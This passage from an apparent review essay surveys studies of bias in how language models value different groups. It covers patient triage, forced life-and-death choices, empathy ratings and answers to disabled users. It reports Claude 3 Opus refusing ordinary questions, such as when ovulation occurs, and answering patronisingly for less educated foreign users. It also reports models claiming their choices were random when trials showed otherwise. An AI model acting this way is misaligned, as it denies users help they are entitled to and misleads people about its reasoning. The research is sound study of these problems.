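*New Data Reveals Political Bias in LLMs* (Arctotherium, 2025) and related articles applied the exchange-rate method to newer models and more kinds of people. Most models valued the lives of men, white people and US immigration officers less than those of other groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at about an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one. GPT-5 valued the lives of non-white groups almost equally, but white lives at only about a twentieth as much. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, gave very similar results on race, so the pattern is not limited to American models.

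Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the exception. According to Statement's *Are AI models racist?*, it valued a white life at 0.94 Hispanic lives, a Black life at 0.98, and an Arab or East Asian life at 1.01. Arctotherium suspects that xAI aimed for this result. Grok's near-equal rates show that the method does not produce large racial gaps in every model, so the forced choice alone probably did not create the gaps in the others.

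The immigration results are the hardest to interpret as judgments about people. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other group in the comparison and "illegal aliens" less than every group except immigration officers, though the two terms describe largely the same people. The terms usually appear in writing that differs in tone, and the model's choices may reflect that difference.

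Tone might also explain a later result by Arctotherium, in which most models valued environmentalists and socialists over capitalists. The models could have picked up approval of some groups from their training text or from the people who rated their answers. Environmentalists are not a disadvantaged group in the usual sense, and nothing suggests they are rarer in training data than capitalists.

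These reruns use the original method, so the objections about wording and reasoning apply to them too. Their rankings are probably more informative than their ratios. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the ratio between undocumented immigrants and immigration officers was about 7,000, which reflects the exponential in the formula as much as it reflects the model.

### Thirty thousand hospital decisions

Medical cases allow a stricter comparison, because the researcher can state how much each patient needs the treatment. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) had a GPT-5 chat model make 30,618 choices between pairs of patients in October 2025. The choices covered seven scenarios, including an early specialist appointment, a place in a home-monitoring programme and financial support from a hospital's foundation. They told the model that both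 patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit.

The patients varied in age, gender, race, appearance, occupation, public profile, donations and connections to the hospital's leaders. Each pair differed in at least two of these eight attributes, so Gandhi and Balas used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each one separately. They report the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, so a value of 1 means no difference.

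| Patient | Compared with | Odds ratio | Change in chance of selection, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 16.48 | +30.7 |
| Black | White | 8.07 | +16.3 |
| Asian | White | 4.83 | +12.8 |
| Non-binary | Man | 3.72 | +10.0 |
| Woman | Man | 2.35 | +6.8 |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service worker | 0.679 | −2.6 |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 0.234 | −8.9 |
| Major donor | Non-donor | 0.092 | −18.0 |
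| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 0.121 | −19.4 |
| High-status occupation | Hourly or service worker | 0.064 | −19.5 |

An odds ratio of 16.48 would raise an even chance of selection to 94%, a gain of 44 percentage points. The reported gain is only 30.7 points because the model also strongly favoured whichever patient came first in the prompt, choosing that patient 76.6% of the time.

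A patient who is already likely to win can't become much more likely to win. Suppose that being listed first gives a patient odds of 10 to 1 against an otherwise identical patient, a 91% chance of winning. An Indigenous patient listed first against a White patient then has odds of about 165 to 1, or a 99% chance. Listed second, the Indigenous patient has odds of 1.65 to 1, or a 62% chance. The average of these chances is about 81%, or 31 points above even, which almost matches the published figure.

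The odds of 10 to 1 are illustrative. The overall rate of 76.6% implies odds of about 3.3 to 1, which would leave a gain of 41 points. But that rate comes from pairs who usually differed in several ways, and those differences often outweighed the effect of order. Between two otherwise identical patients, coming first probably mattered much more. Gandhi and Balas also found that most attributes had different effects depending on which patient had them, so no single figure for position describes the whole pattern.

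A clinician who asked this model to choose between two patients could change the outcome by typing their names in a different order. This order effect is at least as troubling as the effect of race, and it is unrelated to anyone's moral weight.

Most of the other effects favour people whom many readers would consider disadvantaged. The default person described earlier, often male and white, does badly here, which is strong evidence against similarity-weighting in this setting. The models favour Indigenous patients most, then Black, then Asian, then White patients, which is also roughly the order someone familiar with North American debates about inequality might expect from compensatory weighting.

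Two results do not fit. Unemployed patients did slightly worse than hourly workers, although the unemployed are presumably worse off. Patients aged 90 did much worse than those aged 60, while being 30 made no clear difference. Similarity-weighting would predict the penalty at 90 if the default person is a young or middle-aged adult. However, the penalty may have had nothing to do with resemblance. The model may have treated a 90-year-old's prognosis as worse despite being told it was the same, or it may have given 90-year-olds lower priority because they had already had a long life.

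The penalty for high-status jobs also has several possible causes. It was largest in the scenario about financial support, where the odds ratio fell to 0.014, and Gandhi and Balas suggest that the model may have inferred that a banker does not need the money. In the terms introduced earlier, that would be a judgment about the patient's stake rather than the patient's weight. But the penalty appeared in all seven scenarios, and it also applied to surgeons, though less strongly than to chief executives. The model may have assumed that well-connected people can get care elsewhere, or it may have been avoiding the appearance of favouritism.

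The model had to choose between patients and could not suggest a coin toss or refer the case to a doctor. Gandhi and Balas think this probably exaggerated the effects. But the model also scored every patient's priority from 0 to 100, and Indigenous patients received about 17 points more than White patients, a larger gap than choosing one patient required. The scores are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because the model produced them together with its choice and may have adjusted them to fit it.

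### Four people and a 25% baseline

White Circle's *KillBench* (2026) covers more models and a wider range of attributes. The company tested 15 models from nine developers in 20 life-and-death scenarios, in which the model had to choose either a target or someone to rescue. Each scenario described four people who were identical except for one attribute, such as nationality, religion or type of phone. A model with no preference should pick each person about 25% of the time. White Circle ran over 1.35 million trials in six languages and found that every model departed significantly from that rate.

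Across all the models, Israelis fared best, followed by Nigerians, Indians and Mexicans. Russians fared worst, followed by Australians, French people and Turks. Similarity-weighting does not explain why Australians, who are culturally close to Americans and write in English, did so badly, nor does compensation explain why Turks and Indonesians did worse than Americans despite coming from poorer countries.

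The tone of what people write about each country might explain some of this. White Circle suggests that Western news coverage, or the views of the people who label training data, could explain how Western models treat Russians and French people. Hostile coverage since the invasion of Ukraine could plausibly explain the treatment of Russians, but not of Australians. Developers' choices may also matter. Jewish people were among the best-protected religious groups, which White Circle attributes to post-training against antisemitism.

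The models also differed from each other. Grok 4.1 targeted Chinese people most, whereas models from OpenAI and Anthropic targeted Americans slightly more often than Chinese people. Grok 4.1 had the highest overall bias score, even though the earlier Grok 4 Fast had looked nearly impartial in Arctotherium's tests of race and sex. These results cover different versions and attributes, but they suggest that a model can treat a few closely watched groups equally without being impartial in general. Results for atheists also varied between tests. GPT-4o valued atheists far above Christians, but in White Circle's scenarios atheists were among the religious groups that the models targeted most.

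Amputees were among the most protected people, and people without a phone were among the most targeted. GPT-5.3 targeted the person without a phone 2.9 times as often as it would have if it chose evenly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 3.3 times as often. White Circle has no explanation for this. People without a phone are often poor, old or isolated, so compensatory weighting predicts that the models would protect them. Similarity-weighting correctly predicts that the models would target them, since most adults in recent text own a phone. Standing out in a list of phone owners does not by itself explain the result, because amputees also stand out and the models protected them. The phone result is therefore one of the few in these experiments that favour similarity-weighting, although a single unexplained attribute is weak evidence.

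Refusal rates varied a good deal with the required answer format. The results cover only the cases in which a model agreed to choose, and some models did so far more often than others. White Circle also found that models often described their choice as random when hundreds of trials showed that it was not. A user who sees only one answer could not notice this.

### Compensation, artefact or priority?

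These experiments have at least three plausible interpretations. The first is that post-training has taught models to favour groups they associate with disadvantage. A model could overlearn its training against demeaning minorities, much as Occhipinti and colleagues' tuned models overestimated how much offence Black annotators would take. This explains the results on race, gender and status well, but it explains the results on unemployed people, people without phones and Indonesians less well.

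There is little direct evidence that post-training is the cause. Gandhi and Balas say their study cannot identify a cause. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and they suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. Pretraining on sympathetic writing about poor countries, such as charity appeals, could also produce similar preferences. Giving a model the same choices before and after post-training would directly test the effect of post-training.

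The second reading is that the preferences are mostly artefacts of forcing a choice. The results with a neutral option, reworded prompts and reasoning suggest that forcing a choice explains much of the preferences' size, but it explains their direction less well. A bias towards the first option or the letter "A" cancels out when researchers average over both orders, yet the preference for some groups remains. Even a weak preference that only breaks ties could matter in practice, because if a hospital used one model to settle thousands of close cases, the same groups would lose nearly every time.

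The third reading is that the models' choices reflect a defensible moral judgment. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Someone from a group with a history of poor treatment may well have had a harder life, and Gandhi and Balas accept that some of the model's choices look more defensible on this view. Their main concern is that nobody chose or stated these priorities, so patients and doctors have no way to challenge them.

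A prioritarian would care about hardship itself and treat group membership as a rough guide to it at best. The models often seem to respond more to group membership than to hardship. GPT-5 gave a large advantage for race, an indirect sign of hardship, and a small penalty for unemployment, a more direct one. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed its treatment of the same immigrants when their label changed. Both results fit compensation based on group labels better than a considered concern for the worst off.

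An experiment could separate these two readings by describing each patient's life in detail. Suppose the Ohioan who needs a kidney grew up in foster care and has often been homeless, while the patient from Laos comes from a wealthy family in the capital. A model that gives priority to the worse off should choose the Ohioan. If a model still chose the patient from Laos, it would be responding to nationality rather than hardship.

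## Do distant people fare worse when no choice between lives is posed?

Distant people fare worse in some tasks, but seldom in the way that similarity-weighting predicts. Most of what a model does for people, such as answering a question, rating how urgent a case is or guessing how somebody feels, doesn't involve choosing between them. These tasks are better than forced choices for detecting similarity-weighting, because the model is less likely to process them as tests of its fairness. Foreign, poor or less educated people do fare worse in several of them, but a mistake about facts usually explains the gap at least as well as low concern does.

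### What models profess

When asked directly, most models endorse more concern for strangers than people do. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire from moral psychology. Five of its nine statements measure impartial beneficence, roughly the view that we should do as much good as we can for anyone, near or far. One of the five is that people should care equally about everybody on the planet and should not favour those who are physically or emotionally close to them. The models rated their agreement from 1 to 7. The researchers worded the instructions in six ways and reversed the scale in some of them, so that a habit of picking high numbers would cancel out.

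An earlier sample of 282 people averaged 3.65 on these five statements. Ten of the models scored significantly higher, up to 6.14 for Gemma 1.1 7B, a small model from Google. Larger models were closer to the human average, with GPT-4 at 3.64, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 3.15 and Claude 3 Opus at 3.13. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The scale is also an imprecise measure of impartiality. Its other statements are about whether we must give up a leg to save someone, donate a kidney or give away money we don't need. A model could value everyone equally and still find these sacrifices too demanding, so Claude 3 Opus's low score doesn't necessarily mean that it favours people nearby.

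Models also seem to have learned that people favour those close to them. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models nearly always answered that reporting the crime is right, even when the culprit was close to the witness. When asked what people actually do, they predicted that people report the crime much less often as the relationship grows closer. When asked "Do you report it in that situation?", they answered much as they had about what is right. A model can therefore predict human favouritism in detail without claiming to share it, which matters for any test that has the model speak as somebody else.

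### Rating other people's feelings

The persona experiment by Hou and colleagues is the most thorough test of this kind. It used 6,050 short accounts of events in people's own words, each linked to one of twelve emotions, such as sadness after dozens of job rejections. The researchers gave the model a persona, such as "a white person", told it which group the narrator belonged to, and asked it to rate the strength of the narrator's emotion from 0 to 100. They tried every pairing of persona and narrator within each category, covering race or ethnicity, 21 nationalities and five religions.

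Averaging over all the events gives one number for each pairing. These numbers form a grid, with personas down the side and narrators across the top. Hou and colleagues standardised each grid by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The empathy gap score is then

δ = (mean standardised rating for same-group pairs) − (mean standardised rating for different-group pairs)

Suppose there are only two groups, A and B, with these average ratings:

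| | Narrator from A | Narrator from B |
|---|---|---|
| Persona from A | 54 | 48 |
| Persona from B | 46 | 52 |

The mean is 50 and the standard deviation is about 3.16. The same-group ratings are 4 and 2 points above the mean, an average of 3 points, or 0.95 standard deviations. The different-group ratings average 3 points below the mean, or −0.95 standard deviations, so the score is δ = 0.95 − (−0.95) = 1.90.

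If every difference in the grid were a tenth as large, same-group narrators would be ahead by only 0.6 points instead of 6, but δ would still be 1.90 because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A high δ means that group membership accounts for much of the variation in the ratings, however small that variation is.

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
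| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.33 | −0.19 |

To see what chance alone would produce, the researchers shuffled the rows and columns of each grid 10,000 times and recalculated δ each time. Every score for race and nationality fell outside the range that covered 95% of the shuffled scores, but the religion scores for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B fell inside it.

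The gap for Llama 3.1 8B is also large in raw points. Its grids had standard deviations of 15.4 for race, 12.3 for nationality and 18.7 for religion. Multiplying these by δ gives gaps of about 27, 29 and 37 points on the 100-point scale. The 70B model presumably learned from much the same text, but its δ scores are far lower. Biased training data therefore can't fully explain the gap, unless the larger model learned to discount the bias.

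### What a persona does to the result

Hou and colleagues measured similarity between the narrator and the persona, whereas the hypothesis concerns similarity between the narrator and the people prominent in the training data. If similarity to those people mattered, the same narrators should receive high ratings whichever persona the model adopted. Llama 3.1 8B did rate some narrators higher overall. Asian narrators received the lowest ratings, but the highest went to Hispanic narrators rather than White narrators, who are closest to the default person.

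The lowest rating in its nationality grid came from a Palestinian persona judging an Israeli narrator, and a Ukrainian persona judging a Russian gave a similar rating. Enmity is a better explanation than unfamiliarity, because the training data describes all four peoples at length. This fits the finding by Cikara and colleagues that rivalry reduces empathy between groups more than mere difference does.

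Giving a model a persona also invites it to predict how such a person would respond. A low rating may then accurately reflect human prejudice, as with the predictions about witnesses who protect their relatives. The effect of stricter instructions supports this reading. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to keep strictly to its persona, its nationality score rose from 2.40 to about 3.8 and its average rating fell from 44 to between 21 and 25, although the narrators were the same. With the same instructions, the 70B model's religion score fell to −1.20 in one version, meaning that its personas rated the feelings of other religions' members as stronger than those of their own religion's members.

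The ratings most relevant to the hypothesis are those in which the persona was "a person", but δ excludes them. Llama 3.1 8B gave higher ratings when either the persona or the narrator had no stated group. The result for narrators could arise if the model responds most strongly to the feelings of a default person, but the other three models showed no consistent pattern. Llama 3.1 8B also showed smaller gaps when its persona was White, and Hou and colleagues suspect that it treats an unspecified persona as White. If they are right, its ordinary behaviour resembles that of its least biased persona, and δ overstates the bias that most users would encounter.

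Users can also change a model's moral judgments by revealing their profession, even when the model isn't instructed to play a role. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) reports 12,000 conversations in which the user talked neutrally about work in one of twenty professions and then asked how wrong an act was. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36 points out of 100 between professions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rating for killing hardly changed. The models rated how wrong acts were and did not rate anyone's suffering.

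### The price of an hour

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models valued the time of users in 193 countries. The models acted as assistants to users who had arrived for an appointment and could get some money back by waiting an extra hour. The researchers varied the offer in 49 steps from $1 to $25 and estimated the amount at which each model switched from refusing to accepting. They capped the estimates at $1 and $25.

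All five models set the highest price for users in Europe. Four set the lowest for users in Africa, and Mistral Large 3 set its lowest for users in South America. Part of this gap is expected, since hourly wages differ between countries and a dollar buys more in a poor one. He and colleagues therefore fitted a line relating each model's prices to national income per person, adjusted for the cost of living, and counted how many countries in each continent lay above it.

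| Continent | Average price (US$) | Countries priced above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7.5 | 52.9% |
| Asia | 8.8 | 28.2% |
| Europe | 12.2 | 52.4% |
| North America | 9.3 | 40.9% |
| Oceania | 9.2 | 64.5% |
| South America | 8.7 | 23.9% |

After this adjustment, Africa does about as well as Europe. One wording of the prompt inflates the African figure, because Claude Haiku 4.5 answered it with $25 for most countries, rich or poor. But the other four models still average about 51% for Africa, so the result does not depend on that wording.

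After the adjustment, the models still underprice Asia and South America. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both Chinese, put no South American country above the line and only 25% to 30% of Asian ones. Cultural distance from the United States does not explain this well. Uruguayans' survey answers were among those an earlier GPT model matched most closely, while it matched Ethiopians' answers poorly. Oceania does best after the adjustment, although most of its countries are Pacific island nations that rarely appear in the training data. The percentages ignore how far a country is from the line, so a country one cent below it counts the same as one $5 below.

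Nor would a larger and more regular gap reveal low moral weight. If w is the user's weight, B(x) what x dollars are worth to that user and C the cost to them of an hour's wait, the assistant should accept when

w × B(x) > w × C

The weight given to the user appears on both sides and cancels, so an assistant that gave its user even a little weight would accept at the same price as one that gave its user a lot. The price depends only on the model's estimate of what money and time are worth to the user, which is a judgment of the stake, u in the earlier notation. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, average income accounts for over 80% of the variation in price between countries, as expected if the models were estimating earnings.

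The estimates are also unstable. With one of the three wordings, Mistral Large 3's estimate was $25 in all 193 countries. He et al. do not treat income as the correct standard either, and note that people could reasonably object to any difference in how a model values their time. Even an accurate estimate can lead to an unfair result, because a company that offers money to whoever will wait for the least would keep sending poorer customers to the back of the queue.

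### One patient at a time

Hospital triage comes closer to a test of moral weight, because a patient rated less urgent waits longer. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) took the emergency records of about 190 real patients and made twelve copies of each, which differed only in the patient's sex and race. Seven models rated the 2,280 cases one at a time, from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (not urgent).

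Some of the largest gaps were between White men and Native Hawaiian women. In the table, a positive gap means the model rated the women as more urgent.

| Model | White men | Native Hawaiian women | Gap | Gap when the model reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.78 | 2.17 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
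| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | −0.14 |

The other three models had gaps below 0.05 in either direction. Two of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the reasoning model o3-mini, showed no significant effect of race or sex.

Similarity-weighting predicts that Native Hawaiian women would do badly, because little of the training data describes them, but they came first or close to it in several models. Compensatory weighting fits the results better, but it also has exceptions. GPT-4o rated American Indian patients as the least urgent, whereas the GPT-5 model that Gandhi and Balas tested favoured Indigenous patients the most. Lee and colleagues describe White men as consistently the least preferred group, but their own averages support this in only three of the seven models.

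The gaps in rated urgency mostly shrank when the models reasoned through the case, which points to a quick association with the group label. If the models had rated some groups as more urgent because they expected them to be in worse health, reasoning should have preserved the gaps. That expectation would be an error about need, or perhaps a reasonable inference, rather than a difference in moral weight. Lee and colleagues suspect that post-training is the source, though they did not test models from before that stage.

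The largest audit of this kind, by Omar and colleagues, collected 1.7 million outputs from the thousand emergency cases described earlier. An earlier version, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), reports effect sizes for 500 cases and 432,000 responses. Nine models answered four questions about each patient: whether the case was urgent, what tests to run, whether to admit the patient and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

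The models were only 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to call a case urgent if the patient was Black, homeless, Native American or transgender. The effect on mental health referrals was far larger. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend an assessment when the patient was homeless. A stereotype about need explains this at least as well as extra concern does, as with the psychiatric referrals discussed earlier.

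Money had the opposite effect on tests. The models recommended more scans for rich patients, as noted earlier, and more often advised no further tests for those with low incomes. Omar and colleagues did not mention insurance or cost in their four questions. The models may have treated poorer patients as unable to pay, or they may have reproduced a pattern from medical records in which richer patients get more scans. Neither explanation requires a model to value a poor patient's life less, but a poor patient with a hidden tumour would still be worse off.

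Telling GPT-4o to avoid bias reduced the bias in 67% of its cases, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary of the final audit.

### Worse answers for some users

The patients in these tests are people the model reads about, and a model might treat the users it talks to differently. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked three models multiple-choice questions after a short introduction from the user. One introduction came from a neuroscientist in Boston, another from a man called Alexei who grew up in a Russian village with little schooling and wrote in broken English.

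To separate schooling from nationality, the researchers also wrote matched introductions with the same hobbies and nearly the same language. The table shows the percentage of school-level science questions each model answered correctly.

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
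| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 showed no significant differences here. Llama 3 8B did much worse when given any introduction of the user, probably because irrelevant personal details distracted it, and it did nearly as badly for the highly educated American as for the less educated Iranian. Of the three models, only Claude 3 Opus had results that fit the worry that distant people fare worse, and even then nationality made little difference for highly educated users. In a separate test on common misconceptions, it answered more accurately for highly educated Chinese users than it did with no introduction.

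Claude 3 Opus was clearly able to give the answers it failed to give. In other settings, a similar gap can arise because a model lacks the relevant knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. An Ethiopian who asks such a model about local customs will get worse answers, however much weight it gives Ethiopians. Poole-Dayan and colleagues ruled out this explanation by using the same questions for every user.

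Part of the loss came from refusals. Claude 3 Opus declined 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions with no introduction. It refused to tell one such user when ovulation occurs and suggested talking about fishing instead. The researchers judged its language patronising or mocking in about 44% of the refusals they reviewed for less educated users, and in under 1% for highly educated users.

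This behaviour is among the most troubling in the literature, but it has at least three possible causes. The model may have given less weight to these users' interests. It may have misjudged the users, and in some refusals it explained that the question lay outside the user's experience and that a guess might mislead. Or it may have confused its own role with the user's. Several responses imitate the user, with phrases such as "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". If the model was imitating an unschooled villager, its answers would be worse even if it gave the user's interests full weight. Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that their invented introductions were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect.

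Newer tests separate some of these causes. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models to complete sentences on sensitive topics such as race and religion. In some prompts the user stated an identity, for example "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while in others the request was written in African American English or Singaporean English. Stating a Black identity made refusals more common and moved the answers further from a reference text. Using the dialects cut refusals to nearly zero and moved the answers slightly closer to the reference text.

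If the models cared less about Black users, both explicit identity words and dialect should have made the answers worse. Haq and Saldías think that explicit identity words trigger the models' safety training but dialect does not, which would explain why their dialect prompts got more negative content, particularly about politics and religion. The dialect prompts were artificial, with one rewritten instruction for each dialect, so real speakers might get different results.

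Broken English can lower the quality of an answer even when the user states no identity. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated real Chinese writing-help requests into English of varying fluency and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. They scored fluency from 1 to 4 on separate dimensions, including vocabulary and organisation. A one-point improvement on a dimension raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Going from 1 to 4 on the most influential dimension would therefore add only about 0.4 points.

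The models corrected spelling and grammar but copied deeper features of the request, so a poorly organised prompt tended to produce a poorly organised reply. This can happen without any judgment about the user's worth, and a fluent writer who typed a careless prompt would also get a worse reply. It still harms the people who most need help with their English. Zhou and colleagues point out that even if these users can repair the answer in later messages, they need more time to get the same result.

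The differences are smaller still when users ask for ordinary advice. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model did not refuse any user, whatever their age, sex or nationality. Tone varied between users, but differently in each model. GPT-4 was most positive towards older American-born men and hedged more with younger users, while the Llama model was most positive towards younger men and least positive towards older immigrant women.

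### Patients gain where users lose

Models tend to give more urgent care to groups that many readers would consider disadvantaged, both when they must choose between patients and when they rate patients one at a time. This pattern reverses mainly when the disadvantaged person is the user, or when the model has to guess what somebody can afford or understand.

Post-training could explain part of this if it corrects how a model treats a patient labelled Black but not how it treats a Russian villager who asks about ovulation. The result would be the mix of visible correction and hidden bias discussed earlier in the kidney example.

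The two kinds of test also measure different things. Gandhi and Balas told their model that both patients had the same need and prognosis, which made mistakes about the stakes less likely. In the indirect tests, the model mostly has to infer the stakes, so stereotypes about health, income and schooling can affect the result. A model could favour poor patients when their need is stated and still underestimate that need when it is not. The two sets of results would then be consistent, and neither would support similarity-weighting.

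Differences between models are a weaker explanation. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested systems from 2024, while the hospital choices came from a GPT-5 model, so newer training may have removed some of the neglect. However, in the audit by Omar and colleagues, the same models, tested on the same set of cases, called homeless patients urgent slightly more often but recommended fewer tests for patients with low incomes.

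## How do models treat disabled people?

Models tend to favour disabled people when choosing whom to rescue, but they often answer questions about disability badly and rank disabled job applicants lower. A poor result may reflect low concern, but stereotypes or a lack of knowledge explain most of the evidence better.

Physical and sensory disabilities are a useful test of whether models weight moral concern by similarity or by cognitive capacity. A blind adult differs from the able-bodied default person that Tan and Lee found in all five of their models, but has the same cognitive abilities as a sighted adult. Similarity-weighting therefore predicts that a model will give the blind adult less weight, while capacity-weighting predicts no difference. Both predict less weight for people with severe cognitive disabilities, whose case also raises questions about moral status.

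### Worse answers about disability

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) compared models' answers to paired questions, one neutral and one mentioning a disability. They had GPT-4o invent personas, such as a doctor or a patient, in education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology. For each persona, GPT-4o wrote a neutral question and another with a blank for the disability, and the researchers removed unsuitable questions by hand. For example, one neutral question asks how parents can support their children's education at home, and its partner asks the same about children with vision impairments. The researchers filled each blank with nine kinds of disability in turn, which produced 2,106 pairs from 234 neutral questions.

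The researchers put the questions to 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and many small open models, and scored the answers automatically. They measured tone with a program that looks words up in a list of positive and negative terms, and stereotyping with a classifier that estimates how favourably a text portrays people. Another language model rated accuracy and general quality, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with human ones. For five of the nine categories, the table gives the share of pairs in which the answer about disability scored at least 5% worse than the neutral one.

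| Disability | Accuracy and quality | Tone | Portrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 47.6% | 60.1% | 56.5% |
| Hearing | 42.2% | 67.4% | 60.8% |
| Mobility | 42.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Mental health and behaviour | 37.2% | 43.7% | 47.3% |
| Vision | 37.0% | 51.5% | 60.7% |

Accuracy and quality fell in 29% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 49% for GPT-4o and 57% for the smallest Qwen model. These drops were most common for technology questions (48%) and least common for education questions (34%).

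These figures count how often an answer got worse, not by how much. If mentioning a disability had no effect, up to half of the pairs would still come out worse by chance. So 44% is compatible with no effect, and 60% is a moderate tilt toward worse answers. The average scores are better evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, they were significantly worse on all three measures when the question mentioned a vision impairment.

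Tone is weak evidence of concern, because an honest answer about deaf travellers has to mention the difficulties they face, and a word list may count the words describing those difficulties as negative. The factual errors are better evidence. Llama 3.1 8B suggested wheelchair accommodations for people with vision impairments, and Braille and screen readers for people with hearing impairments. One answer recommended a nonexistent credit card for people with mental illness.

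When a model offers Braille to deaf people, it seems to be treating disabled people as one group with one set of needs, much as Kanwal and colleagues' reasoner with limited resources groups similar beings together. Low concern for deaf people would not explain this mistake. Larger models generally lost less accuracy, which also suggests a lack of knowledge, although their tone and portrayal scores were no better.

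### Disabilities that general advice leaves out

In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models 35 questions about accessibility that named no particular disability, such as how workplaces could become more welcoming. They counted how many of the same nine categories each answer covered. Average coverage ranged from 44% for a small Qwen model to 64% for GPT-4.1.

Most models regularly mentioned vision, hearing and mobility, and GPT-4.1 mentioned vision in over 90% of its answers. Few models mentioned speech impairments in more than 30% of their answers. The models also neglected developmental disorders, mental illness, and conditions such as autism and ADHD.

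Some of these omissions were unavoidable, because the researchers capped each answer at 512 tokens (roughly 400 words), which leaves little room to cover nine kinds of disability. GPT-4.1's first place is also somewhat doubtful, since the same model drafted the questions and scored the answers. But neither problem explains why answers left out speech disabilities more often than vision disabilities.

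Resemblance doesn't explain it either, since someone with a stammer is closer to the default person than someone who is blind. The models may be reproducing what people write about accessibility, much of which concerns ramps, captions and screen readers. Accuracy in AccessEval also dropped most often on questions about speech impairments, as we would expect if the training data contains little about them.

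A hospital that followed such advice might install ramps but not train staff to communicate with patients who cannot speak. Similarly, a driverless car that fails to recognise a wheelchair user endangers that person, whatever value its software assigns to disabled people.

Models can mention disabled people often and still give poor answers. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), people with lived experience of disability judged 525 answers from Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, and a further evaluator settled disputed cases. In the final count, 24% of the answers were judged harmful. The rate was 37% for prompts about vision and 18% for those about neurodiversity and learning, but this comparison is rough because the prompts differed between disabilities.

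Many of the prompts were deliberately hostile, but about 14% of the answers to ordinary questions were harmful too. One answer told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done, probably because the model did not account for what cooking without sight involves. A Deaf user who asked about careers received a list of jobs that Deaf people can have, which is a stereotype. Stereotyping accounted for 42% of the answers that both of their evaluators considered harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 1% of the harmful answers.

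### Mental illness and social distance

People with psychiatric disabilities face a different stereotype, that they are dangerous. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of people with symptoms of conditions such as depression, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They asked each model how likely the person was to be violent, and how willing it would be to socialise with the person or have them marry into the family. The questions come from surveys of the American public. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) had already used them on models including GPT-4o, and found significant stigma, especially towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence.

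Sankar and colleagues had the models reason before answering, and found considerably more stigma in the reasoning than in the answers. One model accepted a woman with depression marrying into the family partly because her condition was treatable, which implies that a chronic illness would count against her. Another refused to spend an evening with a man who heard voices, citing "potential risks during social interaction". The models apparently still treated people with mental illness as dangerous, although in the examples that clinicians annotated, none described mental illness as hopeless or as a moral failing.

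The researchers work for BetterHelp, which sells online therapy and so has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots handle mental illness badly. The questions also reveal little about moral weight, because they are about how a person would affect others, not how much that person's suffering matters. Models have no families, so a model's answer about someone marrying into its family may just be a prediction of what people would say. A fairer test of concern would be to have a model divide a limited budget between treating schizophrenia and treating an equally painful physical illness.

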